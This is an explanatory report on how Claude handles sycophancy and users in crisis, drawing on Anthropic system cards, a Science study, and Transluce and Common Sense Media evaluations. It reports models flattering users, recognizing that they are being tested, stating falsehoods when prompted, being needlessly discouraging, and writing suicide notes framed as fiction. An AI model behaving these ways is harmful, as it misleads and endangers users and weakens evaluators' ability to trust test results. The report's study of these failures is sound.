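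Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, because it changes many things from one model to the next and had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios for comparison. Sycophancy also fell in domains that the scenarios did not cover. Perhaps the model applied what it had learned about relationships to other subjects, or an unrelated change made it less sycophantic everywhere.

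### Newer models, and tests they recognize

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It also reported that "wet blanket" responses, in which Claude is too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. One would expect this if training against flattery also makes a model less pleasant.

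The audits have grown since 2025. Anthropic now runs about 4,100 sessions per model, drawn from some 2,100 scenarios, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The judge scores every transcript on several dozen qualities, including ones unrelated to its subject. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

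In the same card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent models. When a system prompt told it to assert something it knew was false, it complied more often if it judged the harm low. A business could write such a prompt to make Claude praise its customers, although following a prompt like this differs from flattering a user.

Later in September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best overall audit scores of any model so far. The audit covers dozens of behaviors, so the overall score could improve without any change in sycophancy.

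Models increasingly recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

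The objection matters for sycophancy because a model that spots a simulated user might disagree more firmly than it would with a real one. Prefilling tests probably have less of this problem because real people wrote the users' messages, which is a reason to take their worse results seriously.

### Why flattery is popular

The best-known outside study of the subject is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Google's Gemini. On average, the models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

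One set of prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had found the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The technology news site The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home when a park has no bins.

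Reddit voters can misjudge right and wrong. The 51% also can't be compared with Anthropic's 25% for relationships, because the study behind it tested older models, defined sycophancy differently, and used only posts whose author the community had condemned.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how sycophantic replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was set up to be either sycophantic or not.

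| Experiment | Participants | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict; warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict; reply presented as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received non-sycophantic ones. In the live chat, the two groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale in how right they felt, and by half a point in how willing they were to repair the relationship. Every group received a reply, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery hardening people and how much from criticism softening them. The researchers measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. And in a real conflict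 the participant may have been right, so refusing to apologize is not necessarily a bad result.

A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either outcome. This bears on the trade-off that Anthropic proposed, because it suggests that the harm comes from what a reply endorses and not from its friendly tone. In principle, Claude could disagree warmly, but the complaints about Haiku 4.5 and the rise in wet-blanket replies suggest that Anthropic has had trouble training a model to do so.

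Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the same AI again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, also report that people rated the quality of these replies 9% higher. They argue that people return to a model that takes their side, which gives its developer little reason to change it, and that training on users' ratings can then make the model even more sycophantic.

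Anthropic's decisions somewhat support this argument. The company reduced pushback in Opus 4.5 after finding that Haiku 4.5's could feel excessive, and Opus 4.5 then did worst on the prefilling test. But Anthropic also published that result and trained later models to flatter less, so commercial pressure alone does not determine how much Claude flatters. Also, someone who finishes a chat wanting to return may not stay loyal.

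### Long conversation reminders

In 2025 users began to complain about the opposite problem. Some felt that Claude treated them as mentally ill after it received hidden instructions during long conversations, which became known as long conversation reminders.

UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* reproduces parts of the reminder, which users could see in Claude's displayed reasoning. It told Claude never to begin a reply by calling an idea good, great or fascinating, and to evaluate claims critically. If Claude noticed possible signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", it was to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs. Copies that users shared also told Claude to state its concerns openly, without being "infantilizing", and to stay alert even if a conversation had begun harmlessly.

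Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI companion, describes the reminders as text that the system added to the end of a user's message, where the user could not see it, once a conversation passed a certain length or a classifier flagged something. A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence, and the blog favors AI companionship. The post also reports that a new wave of reminders in 2026 surprised people who had recently moved to Claude after OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

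UX Magazine compares the effect to telling staff to stop being friendly to a customer and watch for signs of problems. But the reminders had a sensible purpose. The prefilling tests show that Claude has difficulty changing course once it has been agreeing with someone, and a new instruction late in a conversation could help.

But a conversation's length is a poor sign of illness. Suppose that one long conversation in 1,000 involves a person losing touch with reality. If Claude recognizes every such case and wrongly raises concerns in just 1% of the others, it will alarm about ten healthy people for each person who needs help. A sudden change of tone may also drive away someone who needs help, especially if they have spent the past hour confiding in a much friendlier Claude.

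## What happens when a user is in crisis

Anthropic's December 2025 post on safeguards describes a system for suicide and self-harm that is more targeted than long conversation reminders, which can affect anyone who talks to Claude for long enough. Training shapes how Claude replies to a person at risk, and a separate classifier triggers a notice about where to find human help.

### From a message to a helpline

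Suppose a man asks Claude to improve his résumé and then writes, "Honestly, everyone would be better off without me." Claude should respond with compassion and encourage him to contact a helpline, a mental health professional or someone he trusts. Anthropic's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Anthropic has also trained Claude with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The company judges what makes an answer good based partly on people's feedback and partly on its own view of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

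Meanwhile, the classifier scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts. If it flags the man's message, a banner on Claude.ai offers him ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find services in his country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries. They include the 988 Lifeline in the US and Canada, the Samaritans in the UK and Life Link in Japan.

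Under Anthropic's written protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, the classifier should also recognize people who want to help someone else in distress, as well as fiction that centers on suicide or self-harm. If another user or an outside organization alerts Anthropic to a danger, it follows internal procedures to assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol does not list the actions that can follow, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would ever contact emergency services.

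The classifier can reasonably trigger the banner for fiction, because a novelist can ignore a helpline number. False alarms are therefore more acceptable from the classifier than in Claude's replies. Neither the post nor the protocol gives figures for how often the classifier misses a person at risk, or how many people use the helplines after seeing the banner.

By December 2025 Anthropic had also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The association is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic plans to use the advice in training Claude, designing the product and testing it.

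### What counts as an appropriate reply

Claude can fail by giving too much information or by refusing too much. It is clear, for example, that Claude should not give methods of self-harm to a person in crisis who asks for them, and that it should help a researcher who asks about suicide prevention. In longer conversations, Anthropic also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

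Fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress are harder to handle because the right reply depends on things Claude doesn't know. Suppose 50 people ask for a farewell letter from a character in a story, and one of them is planning to die. If Claude refuses everyone, it lets down 49 writers and may teach the other person to hide their intentions. If it helps everyone, it may write a real suicide note. A gentle question about the story is only a small inconvenience to the writers, but the person at risk may not answer it honestly.

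When Anthropic announced a grant program for research on wellbeing, it noted that a user in distress may not mention self-harm at first, and that ordinary advice on diet and exercise could harm someone with a history of disordered eating.

Anthropic included ambiguous messages in its December 2025 tests, but it published single-message scores only for messages that showed clear risk and for harmless requests. Those high scores come from the cases where the right answer is easiest to identify.

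### Failures in 1,000 tests

Anthropic ran its tests without the system prompt to see how the models tend to behave on their own. The table shows the number of inappropriate responses per 1,000 cases, converted from Anthropic's scores, with the share of appropriate responses in parentheses.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 14 (98.6%) | 13 (98.7%) | 7 (99.3%) | 28 (97.2%) |
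| Multi-turn conversation | 140 (86%) | 220 (78%) | Not given | 440 (56%) |
| Prefilling test | 90 (91%) | 270 (73%) | Not given | 640 (36%) |

The models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests, or fewer than one in 1,000.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout. If the 2025 test used the same rule, a 1.4% chance of failure on each of 11 risky messages would be enough to explain Opus 4.5's result, since 1 − 0.986¹¹ is about 14%. For Opus 4.1, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 27%, but the model failed in 44% of conversations. The older model probably had some further difficulty with long conversations, such as giving way gradually.

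Anthropic calls the prefilling test harder than the multi-turn test because each model has to continue a conversation that contains an older Claude's replies. Opus 4.5 still did slightly better on the prefilling test, but the two tests use different conversations, so the results do not show that it is better at repairing a bad conversation than at avoiding one.

Anthropic wrote or selected the cases to test Claude's handling of this subject, so these figures also don't mean that Claude harms 140 of every 1,000 suicidal users. A response can fail because it is overbearing, which is unhelpful but not necessarily dangerous, and the system prompt and the banner give real users of Claude.ai additional protection. But a person may remain in danger after an appropriate reply, and test cases can miss the ways real people hint at their plans. The scores are more useful for comparing models, and the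 improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is large.

### Later models and the system prompt

Progress since then has been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai.

In early September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests across a range of harmful subjects. Adding the Claude.ai system prompt improved the results, especially for suicide and self-harm. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5's mental health results were comparable to Opus 5's. These results suggest that recent models have held roughly steady after the large gains of 2025. Anthropic has since announced further upgrades to Fable and Mythos in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2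 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The system prompt can make a large difference, as Anthropic found in tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model. In single-message tests covering 16 subjects, the model gave about 53 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests without the prompt and about five with it. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to about three per 1,000 with the prompt. In multi-turn child safety tests, the share of appropriate conversations rose from 84% to 100%.

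A system prompt is easier to change than a model, so Anthropic can correct a weakness quickly. But the correction doesn't reach apps that other companies build on Claude with their own prompts, and the protocol provides for crisis detection only in Anthropic's consumer app. So the scores without a system prompt are a better guide to how Claude behaves in other companies' apps, unless those companies add their own safeguards.

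### Transluce's simulated users

Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, face lawsuits over people who died by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published a large outside evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in crisis.

Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 model variants that Anthropic and other developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

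The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through developer access, because they are no longer available in the consumer apps, where they may have behaved differently.

Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. This is reassuring, but the study averaged only about 650 conversations per variant, and a model with no failures in 650 conversations could still plausibly fail in as many as one in 200 similar ones.

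Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a person's situation as a task. Recent models wrote fiction about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user, and sometimes helped with farewell notes to loved ones. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), models increasingly combined helpful and harmful content in a single response, for example by advising the user to seek support and then providing the requested text. A test that only checks whether a response mentions a helpline would wrongly pass many of these responses.

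Apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through developer access. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the Claude.ai system prompt especially improves responses about suicide and self-harm. Transluce's conclusion covers more than one company, so Claude may be an exception. Anthropic may also have improved its prompt by fixing failures in its own tests, in which case the prompt would help more on those tests than on conversations Anthropic had not anticipated. Anyone could investigate this with Claude, because Transluce has published its simulated users, grading rules and transcripts.

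Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations, to make the study's simulated users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their developer services. Outsiders can't check whether the patterns fairly represent the original chats. But Transluce designed the evaluation, published the data on how people use the chatbots, and released a template of its agreements with the companies. The cooperation probably made the tests more realistic, but it also made Transluce dependent on companies whose products it was judging.

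### Teenagers on an adult product

Users must confirm that they are 18 or older to open a Claude.ai account. If a user says in a conversation that they are younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it if the reviewers confirm this. In December 2025, Anthropic was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs that a user may be under 18. It had also joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which promotes online safety for children.

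*AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, shows how these rules worked in practice. The nonprofit tested the Claude app and website in January and February 2026. Its testers posed as teenagers aged 13 to 17, using accounts with false ages. They tried free and paid accounts, with the memory feature on and off.

The testers praised Claude's handling of overt crises. When they described suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Claude displayed crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 from the app, and kept encouraging them to seek help even when they tried to change the subject. When one tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused help, Claude kept recommending it. Claude also remembered earlier signs of distress when the same person later asked a question that would otherwise have seemed innocent.

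This protection often disappeared when the tester opened a new chat. A tester who had mentioned suicidal thoughts could then get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had refused to give in the earlier chat. Common Sense Media found such gaps even with memory switched on. Claude could carry every sign of distress into later chats, but then someone who once mentioned suicidal thoughts might find Claude guarded about ordinary medical questions for months.

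Claude's safeguards also weakened when a request was presented as fiction, and Claude wrote a realistic suicide note for a supposed story. In other cases it gave a warning and then the information anyway. When asked how to hide scars, for example, it explained several techniques before asking whether the scars came from self-harm. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which refused to give an injection dose and then explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders count such answers as failures but note that many discourage drug use. These cases are less clear-cut than the suicide note because safety information may prevent an injury to someone who will inject anyway.

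Age checks were unreliable. Claude sometimes asked a tester's age and sometimes didn't in similar conversations, and any suspicion that the user was a minor did not carry over to a new chat. Claude also kept talking to testers despite substantial evidence that they were teenagers. Anthropic reviews flagged accounts before disabling them, so some delay would be understandable, but the teenager can keep using the product in the meantime.

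Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk overall and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice or emotional support. The organization reported that the main failures recurred across testers and conditions, but it gave no failure rates, so its findings can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

### What company and outside tests can show

Anthropic can test a model before release, with and without its system prompt, to measure the prompt's effect. It also has access to real conversations. But it chooses the test cases and the grading rules, and it benefits when its models score well.

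Transluce can test many companies' models with the same simulated users, which gives a fairer comparison than each company's own tests. Common Sense Media examined the product as a teenager would use it, including the age checks. It also found that Claude could lose its caution when the user opened a new chat, a weakness that tests limited to a single conversation can't detect.

None of these tests can show whether Claude's response leads a real person to seek help or keeps them safe. Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to study whether people seek help. It could randomly show users one of two versions of the banner and, with ThroughLine's help, compare how many people in each group contact a helpline. Nobody would lose access to help, and Anthropic would need only the total for each group.

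Anthropic is also offering $5 million for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It wants tests that cover both harmful help and unnecessary refusals, and that check automated grades against expert judgment. Researchers will work independently and publish their tests for any developer to use, though Anthropic will choose which projects to fund.
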